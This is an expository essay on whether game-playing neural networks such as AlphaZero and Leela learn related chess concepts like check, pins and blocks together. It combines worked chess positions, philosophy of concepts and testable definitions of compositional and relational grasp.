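# Whether neural networks learn related concepts together: the evidence from board games

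## Check, pins and blocks, and how networks learn board games

Some neural networks play chess, Go and similar games better than any person. Others, trained on written records of games, can continue a game one move at a time. Neither ability is enough to show what a network has learned about the game. A person who understands check will normally also understand that a pawn can give check, that moving a piece into the way can end a check, and that a piece already in the way may have to stay there. A network might also learn these concepts together, or it might learn each as a separate skill that works where training happened to reward it. The question is which is closer to the truth, and how far experiments on board-game networks can answer it.

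In most of the experiments, a concept is a property that a position has or lacks, such as "the side to move is in check", though philosophers mean more by the word. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) allows any function that assigns a number to a position. One example gives 1 if the side to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. No published experiment seems to have tested check, check by a pawn, blocking and pinning as a group, so the evidence comes from similar concepts and other games, and some of it is much more relevant than the rest.

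### Attack, check and pin

Chess notation names each square by its file (a column, a to h from White's left) and its rank (a row, 1 to 8 from White's side). K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and x marks a capture, so Bxf2 means a bishop takes whatever is on f2. Rooks move any distance along files and ranks, bishops along diagonals, and queens along both. Only knights can jump over other pieces. The king moves one square in any direction. A pawn advances straight ahead but captures one square diagonally forward.

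The other concepts in this section depend on the idea of attack. Under the Laws of Chess published by FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, a piece attacks an enemy piece if the way it moves would let it capture that piece. This is true even if the capture would be illegal because the attacker's own king would then be open to attack. A king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it, and players may not make a move that leaves their own king in check or exposes it to check.

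A player in check has at most three kinds of answer. The king can move to a square that no enemy piece attacks, the player can capture the checking piece, or the player can block by placing a piece between the king and the attacker. Blocking works only against a rook, bishop or queen, and only if there is an empty square in between. In a double check, two enemy pieces attack the king at once. No single block or capture by another piece can deal with both, so the king has to move. If no answer exists, the position is checkmate and the game is over.

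An absolute pin arises when a piece stands alone between its king and an enemy rook, bishop or queen, so that leaving the line would expose the king. (In a relative pin, the piece behind is not the king, so moving away is legal, though often a mistake.) FIDE's articles on how the pieces move contain no separate rule for pins; the ban on exposing one's own king already covers absolute pins. Anyone who knew the rule about check and how a rook moves could work out the pin without knowing the term.

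### A worked position

In the diagram capital letters are White's pieces and small letters Black's, and it is White's turn.

```
8  . . . . r . k .
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . B . . .
2  . . . . . p . .
1  . . . . K . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black's pawns move down the board, so the pawn on f2 attacks e1 and g1, and White is in check. White can't block the check because there is no square between the pawn and the king. The bishop on e3 can't legally capture the pawn because it is the only piece shielding the king from the rook on e8, and Bxf2 would take it off the e-file. White must therefore move the king, which has five legal moves: to d1, d2, e2 or f1, or to f2, capturing the pawn. The king can go to f1 because a pawn does not attack the square straight ahead of it, and to e2 only because the bishop still blocks the rook.

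Taking one piece off the board at a time pulls the concepts apart.

| Position | Check | Pin | Legal moves for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shown | from the pawn | on the bishop | Kd1, Kd2, Ke2, Kf1, Kxf2 |
| Without the rook | from the pawn | none | the same five, and Bxf2 |
| Without the bishop | from pawn and rook | none | Kd1, Kd2, Kf1, Kxf2 |
| Without the pawn | none | on the bishop | Kd1, Kd2, Ke2, Kf1, Kf2 |

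A player who had only learned "if a pawn gives check, take the pawn" would be right about the position without the rook but wrong about the original. Removing the bishop opens the file, which turns the check into a double check and makes Ke2 illegal. Removing the pawn ends the check, but the bishop still has no legal move, so a player who considered the king's safety only when the king was in check would get that position wrong.

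A piece that blocks a check is, by definition, in an absolute pin, because it stands alone on the line between the attacker and the king. For example, suppose the pawn is gone and the bishop starts on c1. The rook now gives check down the open file, and White can block with Be3. The bishop is then pinned, in the arrangement of the table's last row with Black to move.

Two positions that differ in only one respect form a minimal pair. If a system answers differently on the two, the experimenter can trace the change to that difference. Isolating a single difference is harder than it looks. Removing the rook removes the pin, but it also removes Black's strongest piece, which is enough to sharply change any sensible estimate of who is winning. Moving the rook from e8 to a8 makes a better pair, because both sides keep the same material and the only change to the list of legal moves is the addition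 of Bxf2.

### How a network learns a game

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, combines them using adjustable weights called parameters, and passes the results on. A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input. They change with the board position, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

Most of the game-playing networks that researchers have examined follow AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network receives the board as a stack of 8 × 8 grids. Each type of piece has one grid for the player and another for the opponent, and a few more grids cover information such as castling rights and repeated positions. No grid marks attacked squares, checks or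 pins, so the network has to compute them from where the pieces stand. Some earlier chess programs supplied this kind of information. KnightCap's network, for example, used a table of which pieces attack or defend which squares. The version of AlphaZero's network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each, or 256 for every square of the board. One would look for a concept such as check in these activations.

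The network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each move, and the value estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In symbols, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $s$ is the position and $\theta$ the parameters. The chess policy has 4,672 entries, one for each of the 73 ways a piece might move from each of the 64 squares.

Training starts from random parameters, and the program then plays against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, which in training means 800 simulated continuations from the current position. At every step of a simulation the search leans towards moves that it has tried seldom, that the policy rates as probable and that have led to positions with a good value. The moves it ends up visiting most get the highest probabilities in a new distribution, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program picks its move from that. When the game ends,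 the rules give the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The squared term grows as the predicted value gets further from the game's result. The middle term grows when the policy gives little probability to moves that the search ranked highly, and the last term keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the search in the next games. The formula doesn't directly reward the network for recognising checks, so if it learns to, that is because doing so helps it predict results or the moves the search ranks highly.

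Trained with this method, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, without losing. AlphaZero also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same design, but with a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source counterpart to DeepMind's AlphaZero that volunteers build and train. It has the same two outputs as AlphaZero, and according to Haque (2021), it passed AlphaZero's published playing strength in 2020. Newer Leela networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines one with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. This network treats each of the 64 squares roughly as a language model treats a word.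 Each square therefore has its own activations in every layer, which makes it easier to study what the network computes about a particular square, such as e3.

Jenner and colleagues switched off the search and studied the policy alone. This is usually the right choice for questions about concepts, because search can reveal by calculation that a piece is pinned even if the network doesn't represent the pin. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a later study of the same network, describes its play without search as already strong.

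Minimal pairs are difficult to use with AlphaZero and the standard Leela networks because these networks take in the previous seven positions along with the current one, and an edited board no longer fits that history. For example, the double check in the table can arise only if a black pawn captures from e3 onto f2 and opens the file behind it, which contradicts a history with a white bishop on e3. Partly for this reason, the experiments in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) use a version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues had fine-tuned to take only the current board, with no loss of performance.

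### Supplied rules and inferred rules

Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero has "perfect knowledge of the game rules". The program around the network uses the rules to work out the position after each move, to recognise the end of a game and to list the legal moves. It sets the policy's probability for every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest, which is called masking. Leela has 1,858 move outputs, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). Researchers who run Leela tend to keep the mask. For example, the experiments in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) apply one at every decision.

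In the worked position, the raw policy could put nine tenths of its probability on Bxf2 and nobody watching the games would know, because the mask would delete the move and the program would play one of the five legal ones. A network of this type can play well without representing legality anywhere in its activations, and the fact that it always plays legal moves is no evidence that it represents the pin.

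The network may still register the pin. In *Learning to favor legal moves*, a thread in Leela's discussion group, Hanan (2018) asked whether training makes the network better at picking out legal moves or only better at ranking them. Alexander Lyashuk, one of the developers, replied that training sets the target for illegal moves to zero, so the network gives them very low probability even before the mask is applied. This happens because the middle term of the formula pushes up the probabilities of the moves that the search preferred. Since the probabilities of all moves must add up to one, this pushes down every other move, including the illegal ones. If the program applied the mask before computing that term, training would no longer push down the raw scores for illegal moves, and they could take any value. Lyashuk gave no measurements, and Leela's code has changed a good deal since 2018,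 so his answer may not apply to later networks.

Learning to predict the value also pushes the network to learn about pins, though less directly. A pinned bishop can't recapture, and a network that counted on it to recapture would misjudge many results. But a rough sensitivity to pins might be enough to avoid those errors, and it need not be the same sensitivity required to determine whether Bxf2 is legal.

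MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, lies in between. Its network has to predict what follows from each move, and the program masks illegal moves only at the root of the search, which is the current position on the board. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), this works because the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. But *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) shows a search tree from Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row, in which the search places a stone on an occupied point and continues after the game has ended. MuZero still plays well even though its searches run past the end of the game, so a network evidently doesn't have to learn the rules perfectly to support strong play.

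A sequence model for chess is a language model trained to predict what comes next in game records, which are strings such as "e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6". In its plain form, it receives neither a board nor a list of legal moves. To avoid Bxf2 in the worked position, it would have to track where every piece stands from the moves alone and then take account of the rook at the far end of the file. If it fails, the illegal move appears in its output, where an experimenter can count it, so legality is a much more informative measure for a sequence model than for AlphaZero or Leela. A high overall rate of legal moves can still mislead, because pins rule out few of the plausible moves in most positions, and a model that ignored pins altogether could score only slightly lower. Poor play is weak evidence about how well such a model has learned the rules, because its training rewards it for imitating the recorded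 games, including their bad moves.

### Hex and Othello

Some of the most useful experiments use simpler games. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons. The winner is the first to join their two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain of their own colour.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

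Any empty cell is a legal move in Hex, so studies of Hex can show how networks learn useful patterns but little about how they learn rules. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) study an AlphaZero-type player on a 9 × 9 board and accordingly treat a concept as a useful template of cells that recurs across boards. For comparison, they generate boards with the same general statistics but with the template's pieces scattered at random. These matched sets are looser than minimal pairs because scattering several pieces changes more than the one pattern.

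Othello has a closer parallel to the pin. Changing one disc at the far end of a line can make a move legal or illegal, just as the legality of Bxf2 depends on a rook five squares away from the bishop.

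## Whether grasping one concept requires grasping others

Philosophers usually expect someone who has a concept to do more than recognise the property it stands for. A parrot that squawked "check" at every check and at nothing else would identify the right property, but it wouldn't know that the player must now respond, or that blocking with another piece might end the check. Philosophers disagree about how much of that further knowledge is part of the concept and how much only tends to accompany it.

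The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) sets out three positions on whether a word's meaning depends on the meanings of other words. Holists think it depends on the meanings of all the other words in the language. Molecularists think it depends on a fairly small group of them, as "kill" depends on "cause" and "die". Atomists think each word has its meaning independently. Block's *Holism* (1998) treats the meaning of a sentence and the content of a belief as two aspects of one question, so the same positions can be taken on concepts.

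A holist would say that everything a player believes about chess, including which openings are worth playing, helps make the player's concept of check what it is. A molecularist might say that only the concept's ties to attack and king do this. An atomist would say that no belief about chess does, even if every actual player has many such beliefs.

### Arguments for holism

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that we test statements against experience together, "not individually but only as a corporate body". Suppose White plays Bxf2 in the worked position of the last section and an arbiter rejects the move. White knows that something she believed is false, but not what. She may be wrong about how rooks move, have overlooked the rook, or think that a player may expose the king when capturing a checking piece. Quine's argument implies that each statement's meaning depends on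 the whole theory around it if we add the logical positivists' doctrine that a statement's meaning is the way experience would confirm it. Without that doctrine, the argument shows only that evidence works holistically, which an atomist can accept.

Another argument comes from how people learn. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) recalls meeting "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once in his first physics course. He learned how these terms relate to each other and to some familiar ones, and above all how to get the right numbers in answer to questions, but he never learned definitions of them in words he already knew. A chess beginner may well learn "check", "checkmate" and "legal move" in this way, by playing. But the argument supports dependence within a cluster of terms much better than dependence across a whole language, since nobody has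 to learn "momentum" together with "castling".

Both arguments fit a general theory called conceptual role semantics, or inferential role semantics. According to this theory, the meaning of a representation is its role in the thinker's perception, thought and decisions, including the effects it would have in situations that never arise (Block 1997, *Semantics, Conceptual Role*). The easiest example is the word "and", which someone understands if they infer "p and q" from "p" and "q", and "p" from "p and q".

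Brandom's version of this view, in *Articulating Reasons*, is easy to apply to chess. He holds that grasping a concept means knowing, in practice, what entitles you to apply it, what applying it commits you to, and what rules it out. A player is entitled to say that she is in check if an enemy rook has a clear line to her king. Saying so commits her to moving the king, capturing the rook or blocking its line. A bishop standing between the rook and the king rules out a check from that rook. The parrot at the start of this section fails this test, and Brandom himself compares parrots to thermostats, because both respond reliably without understanding their responses. Nelson, in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, thinks that this underrates parrots and that some of their utterances have conceptual content.

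Brandom also treats the use of concepts as essentially linguistic. On a strict reading of this view, AlphaZero does not use concepts, whatever experiments show, because its network makes no claims and gives no reasons. A weaker version would require only that what the network computes about check affects what it computes about blocks and pins in the right way, which experiments can test.

### Where the connections stop

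Nothing so far implies that all of a word's inferences belong to its meaning. Holists usually reach that conclusion by arguing that some of them do and that there is no principled way to separate those from the rest. The second premise comes from Quine's attack on the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by virtue of meaning alone, and synthetic statements, whose truth also depends on the facts. "No bachelor is married" looks analytic because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. Quine argued that the usual explanations of synonymy rely on analyticity, so using synonymy to explain analyticity is circular.

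Block calls the holist's step fallacious. No principled line separates the amount of hair on a bald head from the amount on a head that isn't bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. He points out that the argument can also count against holism. If only analytic inferences can belong to meaning, and no inferences are analytic, then holism faces the same problem as molecularism, since both say that some inferences belong to meaning.

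Michael Dummett held the molecularist view that grasping one concept requires grasping only some others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his objections to holism was that, if it were true, nobody could learn part of a language before mastering all of it. Chess lessons seem to support his view, since children learn how the rook moves before they learn about check, and they can use "check" correctly before they learn about castling.

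A molecularist still has to explain which connections are necessary for grasping a concept. Block lists several proposals, including the analytic inferences, the inferences a thinker finds compelling without further argument, and those that best explain the rest of her use of the word. These proposals could pick out different connections in chess. An experienced player may find it immediately compelling that a pinned piece is a poor defender, even though that isn't part of any definition.

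Holists have a more serious problem explaining how people can share a concept. A grandmaster and a beginner have very different beliefs about checks. If all of those beliefs belong to the concept, the two players have different concepts, and they don't contradict each other when one says "White is in check" and the other says "White is not in check". Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, derive similar consequences from holism, including that no one can ever change their mind, because the belief a person rejects is never quite the one she used to hold.

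Some holists, including Block, reply that it is enough for concepts to be similar, but similarity is hard to measure. Two players share the belief that a check needs an answer only if they mean the same by "answer", and a holist can't assume that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one solution, which is to split meaning into what a word refers to and the role it plays in someone's thinking. This works rather well in chess. If two players sort all positions into checks and non-checks in the same way, they are tracking the same property, and one can then compare what each infers from it. Experimenters can do the same with two networks by defining a concept as a property of positions, without assuming that both networks use the property in the same way.

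Another reply ties meaning to the inferences people *should* make, which vary less than the ones they do make. In the encyclopedia's example, if everything that truly follows from "this is gold" belonged to the word's meaning, the meaning would change whenever gold became more expensive than platinum. The rules of chess are more stable than the price of gold, but too much follows from them. Together with a position, they determine both which moves are legal and the result of perfect play. If the concept of check included everything that follows from the rules, nobody would have the whole concept.

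### Atomism and complex concepts

Atomists explain a word's meaning by its relation to the world. In the version Fodor and Lepore sketch, "dog" means dog because of some causal connection between dogs and uses of the word. Other words play no part in this, so it seems a language could have a word for dogs and no other words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* points out that holists can accept this possibility and still insist that, in a language with many words, the meanings depend on one another.

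Atomists have trouble explaining error. A beginner might say "check" both when she attacks the king and when she attacks the queen. If the word means whatever causes her to say it, for her it means "attack on the king or queen", and she has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that atomists have not agreed on a solution. Researchers face a version of this problem when a number inside a network rises in response to most checks and some attacks on the queen. They need a reason to call it an unreliable sign of check rather than a reliable sign of something else.

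Some concepts are complex, however, and Fodor held that these inherit their content from their parts. "Check by a pawn" is built from "check" and "pawn", so even an atomist would say that having it requires having both. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned Fodor's condition into tests for networks in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*.

Fodor and Lepore use compositionality to argue against conceptual role theories. A language is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Their example is "brown cow". Anyone who knows the two words can infer "brown animal" from it. Someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will also infer "dangerous", but that inference doesn't come from "brown" or from "cow". The inferences people draw are therefore not compositional, so if meanings are compositional, they can't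 be inferential roles.

It doesn't help to replace inferences with degrees of belief. Suppose someone believes that there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, that 10 things are both, and that those 10 are the only dangerous ones. Then

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{cow}) = P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{brown}) = 0.01, \qquad P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{brown cow}) = 1.$$

Suppose instead that she thinks the brown cows are harmless, and that the dangerous things are 10 black cows and 10 brown bears. The first two probabilities are still 0.01, but the last is 0, so the probabilities for the parts don't determine the probability for the whole.

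Chess has both kinds of inference. A player who knows how pawns attack and what a block is could work out that no piece can block a pawn's check, even before seeing one. She could learn that opponents tend to overlook pawn checks, if they do, only from games in which pawns gave check.

Fodor and Lepore conclude that three popular ideas can't all be true: that meaning is inferential role, that meaning is compositional, and that there is no analytic/synthetic distinction. A molecularist can accept the distinction and count only analytic inferences as part of meaning. Block says holists can instead include "dangerous if it is a cow" in the role of "brown", and do the same for every other such inference. Roles then compose trivially, but only because each word's role already contains whatever people believe about its combinations. This doesn't explain how someone understands a combination for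 the first time, and Block accepts that he isn't offering a theory of how people understand sentences. McCullagh goes further in *Do inferential roles compose?* and argues that an inferential theory can account for Fodor and Lepore's examples while meeting their strict requirement.

### Systematicity and the generality constraint

Some dependence between concepts is much less controversial. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that someone who can think one thing can also think others built from the same parts. A player who can think that the rook attacks the bishop can also think that the bishop attacks the rook. Fodor and Pylyshyn used this as an argument against neural networks as models of the mind, because a network isn't guaranteed to have both abilities just by being a network. They accepted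 that a network could implement a system of symbols that has both.

Systematicity also requires that the same concept appear in different thoughts. For example, one thought about the worked position is "an enemy piece that attacks the king gives check", and another is "if the bishop left the e-file, the rook would attack the king". Together they imply that the rook would then give check, but only if "attack" is the same concept in both. A system with one concept of attack for checks and an unrelated one for pins could get many positions right but couldn't make this inference.

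Gareth Evans proposed a similar condition, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that *a* is *F*, she must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* she has an idea of, and that *b* is *F*, for any *b* she can think about. A player who understands "the bishop is pinned" and can think about knights should be able to understand "the knight is pinned", even if every pinned piece she has seen was a bishop.

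Both conditions have awkward cases. A pawn can't pin anything, because it doesn't attack along a line, so it is unclear whether someone who understands "the rook pins the bishop" must also be able to think "the pawn pins the bishop". Fodor and Lepore discuss a similar pair, "John calculated the answer" and "the answer calculated John", and say that systematicity requires the reversed thought only if there is such a thought to have. "The pawn pins the bishop" does seem to be a thought someone can have, since a player can explain why it is never true.

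Both conditions are weaker than holism. They apply only to concepts that a person already has, so a player can satisfy both without having heard of castling. Neither condition specifies which inferences she should draw. She might be able to think that any piece is pinned by any other without knowing that a piece in an absolute pin may not leave the line. This is why Fodor could defend systematicity and still reject the view that inferences make a concept what it is. Recombining concepts and drawing the right inferences between them are separate abilities, so evidence that a network has one is not by itself evidence that it has the other.

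### Concepts defined by rules

Most of these arguments concern words such as "dog" and "gold", and games may be different. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines showing someone a chess piece and saying "This is the king". The explanation works only if the learner already knows the king's role in the game. Otherwise she learns a name for a shape. Wittgenstein adds that she might have learned the game by watching others, without ever stating a rule, so she could know the king's role without being able to describe it.

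In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle distinguishes rules that regulate something people would do anyway from constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern. Table manners regulate eating, which people did before there were manners, but nobody could give checkmate before there was a game like chess. On this view, the rules of chess make it true that a check involves an attack on a king, so this is more than a well-supported belief about checks.

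This also partly answers Quine, who made an exception for definitions that introduce a new expression purely as an abbreviation. He called this "a really transparent case of synonymy created by definition". FIDE's definition of check comes close, although people used the word long before FIDE existed and the definition partly records how they used it. Within a game played under FIDE's Laws, however, the definition settles what counts as check. So "a check is an attack on the king" differs in principle from "checks are often worth looking at first", even if Quine's doubts about "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are justified.

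Chess terms also depend on one another in a more orderly way than the terms of physics. How a piece moves determines which squares it attacks, a king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it, and a move is illegal if it leaves the player's own king in check. This order holds because, under the Laws of Chess, a piece attacks a square even if it could not legally capture there. If an attack required a legal capture, attack would depend on legality, legality on check, and check on attack. A small circle remains, because check is defined in terms of the king, and the king differs from other pieces largely in that the rules about check apply to it.

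All three camps could therefore agree that the concept of check depends on attack and king. A holist already thinks so, a molecularist can count these as the required connections, and an atomist can treat check as a complex concept with attack and king among its parts. But they would only be agreeing about what check is under the rules, which doesn't imply that everyone who uses the word has the definition in mind. A system could in principle classify positions correctly by looking them up in a huge list, without computing attacks. The rules can be used to mark a system's answers, but finding out how it reaches them takes further work.

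### Which links are required

Three kinds of links connect check with related concepts. Definitional links are part of what the rules or the players' terms mean. Deductive links follow from those definitions and the rules. People learn empirical links by playing or studying games.

| Link | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A check is an attack on the king | definitional | FIDE's definition of check |
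| A pawn can give check | deductive | the definition, and how pawns capture |
| No piece can block a knight's check | deductive | knights jump over pieces |
| A piece in an absolute pin may not leave the line | deductive | the ban on exposing the king, and how rooks, bishops and queens move |
| A piece that blocks a check is then in an absolute pin | deductive | what "block" and "absolute pin" mean |
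| It often pays to attack a pinned piece again | empirical | experience of games |

The deduction for a pin is short, but one step is easy to miss. To see that Bxf2 is illegal in the worked position, White has to imagine the board after the move, because the rook attacks the king only once the bishop has moved. Someone who knows every rule involved could still get this wrong by looking only at the current board.

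Mistakes about the different kinds of link therefore mean different things. A player who denies that a check involves the king has some other concept, or is using the word for something else. A player who never exploits pins may understand them fully but play badly. Mistakes about deductive links are the hardest to interpret, because the player may lack the concept or have it and not think it through. Testing the same deduction in many positions helps. A player who allows every pinned piece to move away probably hasn't grasped the connection, whereas occasional slips in crowded positions look more like carelessness.

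The line between deductive and empirical links also depends more on what people can deduce in practice than on logic. The rules determine whether attacking a given pinned bishop wins, so someone with unlimited time could deduce the answer. People rely on experience because the deduction is far too long. It is reasonable to expect anyone who understands check to know the consequences that take only a few steps to deduce, such as the illegality of Bxf2, but not everything that follows from the rules.

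AlphaZero may learn these linked concepts in a different order from a child taught chess. A child usually hears the rule about check first and learns how to use a pin much later. AlphaZero is given no definitions, so it could become good at judging which pins win games while still having only a partial grasp of the rule behind them.

### Understanding as a matter of degree

Researchers in mathematics education have an account that doesn't require a fixed set of connections. In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (1976), Richard Skemp contrasted pupils who know what to do and why with pupils who have only learned rules for getting answers. He compared pupils who only know rules to a visitor who knows a few fixed routes through a town and is lost after one wrong turn. Pupils who also know why are like someone with a mental map, who can find another way. The rule "if a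 pawn gives check, take the pawn" is a fixed route of this kind, and it fails in the worked position.

James Hiebert and Thomas Carpenter made the idea more general in *Learning and Teaching with Understanding* (1992). They describe a learner's knowledge as a network of connected ideas, and say that how well she understands an idea depends on the number and strength of its connections. On this account, the beginner and the grandmaster can both understand check, though the grandmaster understands it better, and a teacher can say that a pupil has connected check to blocking but not yet to pins. The account is compatible with atomism, because it describes how well someone understands an idea and leaves open what makes it that idea.

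The account is less useful for comparing very different learners, because a simple count treats all connections as equal. A player who has a hundred tactical associations for pins but thinks a pinned bishop may capture off the line would score higher than a careful beginner who knows only the rule. The strength of a connection is also difficult to measure. Teachers usually infer it from how quickly and reliably a pupil moves from one idea to another, but a network that takes the same number of steps for every position has no comparable speed to measure.

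## Definitions of compositional and relational grasp that can be tested

An experiment needs a more exact definition than a count of connections. In chess, the attack relation alone is enough to define check, check by a pawn and the absolute pin.

Let $s$ be a position, $k$ the square of White's king and $E(s)$ the set of Black's pieces. Write $A(x,q,s)$ for "piece $x$ attacks square $q$ in position $s$". The symbols ∃, ∧ and ¬ mean "there is", "and" and "not". Then

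$$\text{Check}(s) \iff \exists x\in E(s):\ A(x,k,s)$$

$$\text{PawnCheck}(s) \iff \exists x\in E(s):\ \text{Pawn}(x)\wedge A(x,k,s)$$

White is in check if a black piece attacks the white king, and in check by a pawn if a black pawn attacks it. To define pins, let $s\setminus p$ be the position $s$ with $p$ removed, where $p$ is a white piece other than the king, and let Line($x$) be true if $x$ is a rook, bishop or queen.

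$$\text{Pinned}(p,s) \iff \exists x\in E(s):\ \text{Line}(x)\wedge \neg A(x,k,s)\wedge A(x,k,s\setminus p)$$

A piece $p$ is in an absolute pin if lifting it lets a rook, bishop or queen attack the king when that attacker could not before. The formula needs no separate condition that $p$ stands between the attacker and the king, because lifting $p$ can open the attack only if $p$ was the only piece blocking it.

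In the example position, the pawn on f2 makes the first two formulas true. Removing the bishop from e3 lets the rook on e8 attack e1, so the third formula is true of the bishop. The definitions for Black are the same with the colours swapped.

A fourth formula connects these concepts to moves. If $s_m$ is the position after White's move $m$, then, leaving aside the extra conditions on castling,

$$\text{Legal}(m,s)\iff \text{CanMove}(m,s)\wedge\neg\text{Check}(s_m)$$

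where CanMove means only that the piece moves in the way its kind is allowed to.

### What follows from the definitions

Every check by a pawn is a check, since a black pawn is a black piece. A pawn check can't be blocked, because a pawn attacks only adjacent squares and there is no square between it and the king. A knight check can't be blocked either, because a knight's attack doesn't depend on the squares it jumps over. A rook check can't be blocked when the rook is next to the king, so "rook checks can be blocked" is a useful rule of thumb but doesn't follow from the definitions.

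The definitions also explain why only the king can move in a double check. No other piece can block both attackers, because their lines meet only on the king's square. It also can't block one attacker by capturing the other, because an attacker standing on the other's line would already be blocking that check.

A pinned piece can still give check, because the definition of attack does not depend on whether the attacker may legally move. If we remove the pawn from the worked position, put Black's king on a7 and make it Black's turn, White's bishop on e3 gives check along the diagonal, although it could not legally leave the e-file. A learner who had concluded that pinned pieces are harmless would miss this check.

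A pin also restricts a piece without always stopping it from moving. If White had a rook on e3 instead of the bishop, and the pawn were gone, the rook could move along the file or capture on e8. A pinned knight never has a legal move, because every knight move leaves the line of the pin.

The most revealing case involves the en passant capture. When a pawn advances two squares from its starting place, an enemy pawn that attacks the square it passed over may capture it on the next move, as if it had advanced only one. Suppose Black has just played a pawn from d7 to d5, and the fifth rank now looks like this:

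```
5  K . . p P . . r
   a b c d e f g h
```

White's pawn on e5 could normally capture the pawn on d5 en passant by moving to d6. Here the capture is illegal because it would remove both pawns from the rank and expose White's king on a5 to the rook on h5. White's pawn is not pinned, however, because Black's pawn would still block the rook if White's pawn alone were removed.

This position distinguishes two methods of judging legality that give the same answer in almost every other position. A system that checks only whether the moving piece is pinned will allow the capture, while one that works out whether the king would be under attack afterwards will reject it. Moving the rook from h5 to h4 makes the capture legal, which gives a minimal pair. But the position is rare in real games, so a wrong answer could also come from too little training on en passant.

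### Two different tests

A system has a compositional grasp of a concept if it builds the concept from its parts and can apply it to new combinations of them. In chess, three kinds of piece can pin and five kinds can be pinned (everything except the king), which gives 15 combinations. An experimenter could train a network on 14 of them, leaving out every example of a bishop pinning a knight, and then test it on that combination.

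An experimenter can leave a combination, such as a bishop pinning a knight, out of the training data for the probe or for the network itself. If it is missing only from the probe's training data, success shows that the network represents that combination in the same way as the others, but the network may have trained on thousands of examples of it. Testing whether a network can extend the concept to a new combination requires training it on games without those positions.

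*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses "compositional" more loosely. Part of its evidence for "compositional understanding" is that the model learned early in training to move only its own pieces. Learning this general rule about moves doesn't show that the model builds one concept from others.

A system has a relational grasp if its judgements on different concepts are consistent with the logical relations between those concepts. If it judges that a black pawn gives check, it should also judge that White is in check and that no block is possible. Some relations connect judgements about two positions. For example, a piece that blocks a check in one position is pinned in the position after the move.

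Either kind of grasp can occur without the other. A system that recognised every combination of pinning and pinned piece would have a compositional grasp of pins, but it might still let pinned pieces move off the line of the pin. A system that treated all pieces as attacking like queens could apply the relation between blocks and pins perfectly and still be wrong about which side is in check. Tests therefore have to score consistency as well as accuracy.

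### Scoring several concepts together

Suppose a model is right about check in 95% of positions and right about pins in 90%. If its errors are independent, it will be right about both in

$$0.95\times 0.90 = 0.855,$$

or 85.5% of positions. The joint figure can't be lower than 85%, which happens if the two errors never occur together, or higher than 90%, which happens if every position with an error about check also has one about pins. Independence is thus close to the bottom of a narrow range, and an experimenter needs many positions to tell the possibilities apart.

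If the measured figure is 88%, the model is wrong about both concepts in 3% of positions, six times the 0.5% that independence predicts. Because some positions are harder than others, this pattern can appear even if the model doesn't link the two concepts, as in the following invented example.

| Positions | Share | Right on check | Right on pins | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
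| Crowded | 20% | 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| All | 100% | 95% | 90% | 87.5% |

Within each kind of position the errors are independent, since in crowded positions 0.75 × 0.50 is 0.375. The overall figure is still 87.5%, two points above the prediction, because both kinds of error occur in crowded positions. It is therefore fairer to compare positions of similar difficulty. In crowded positions, a figure well above 37.5% would need another explanation.

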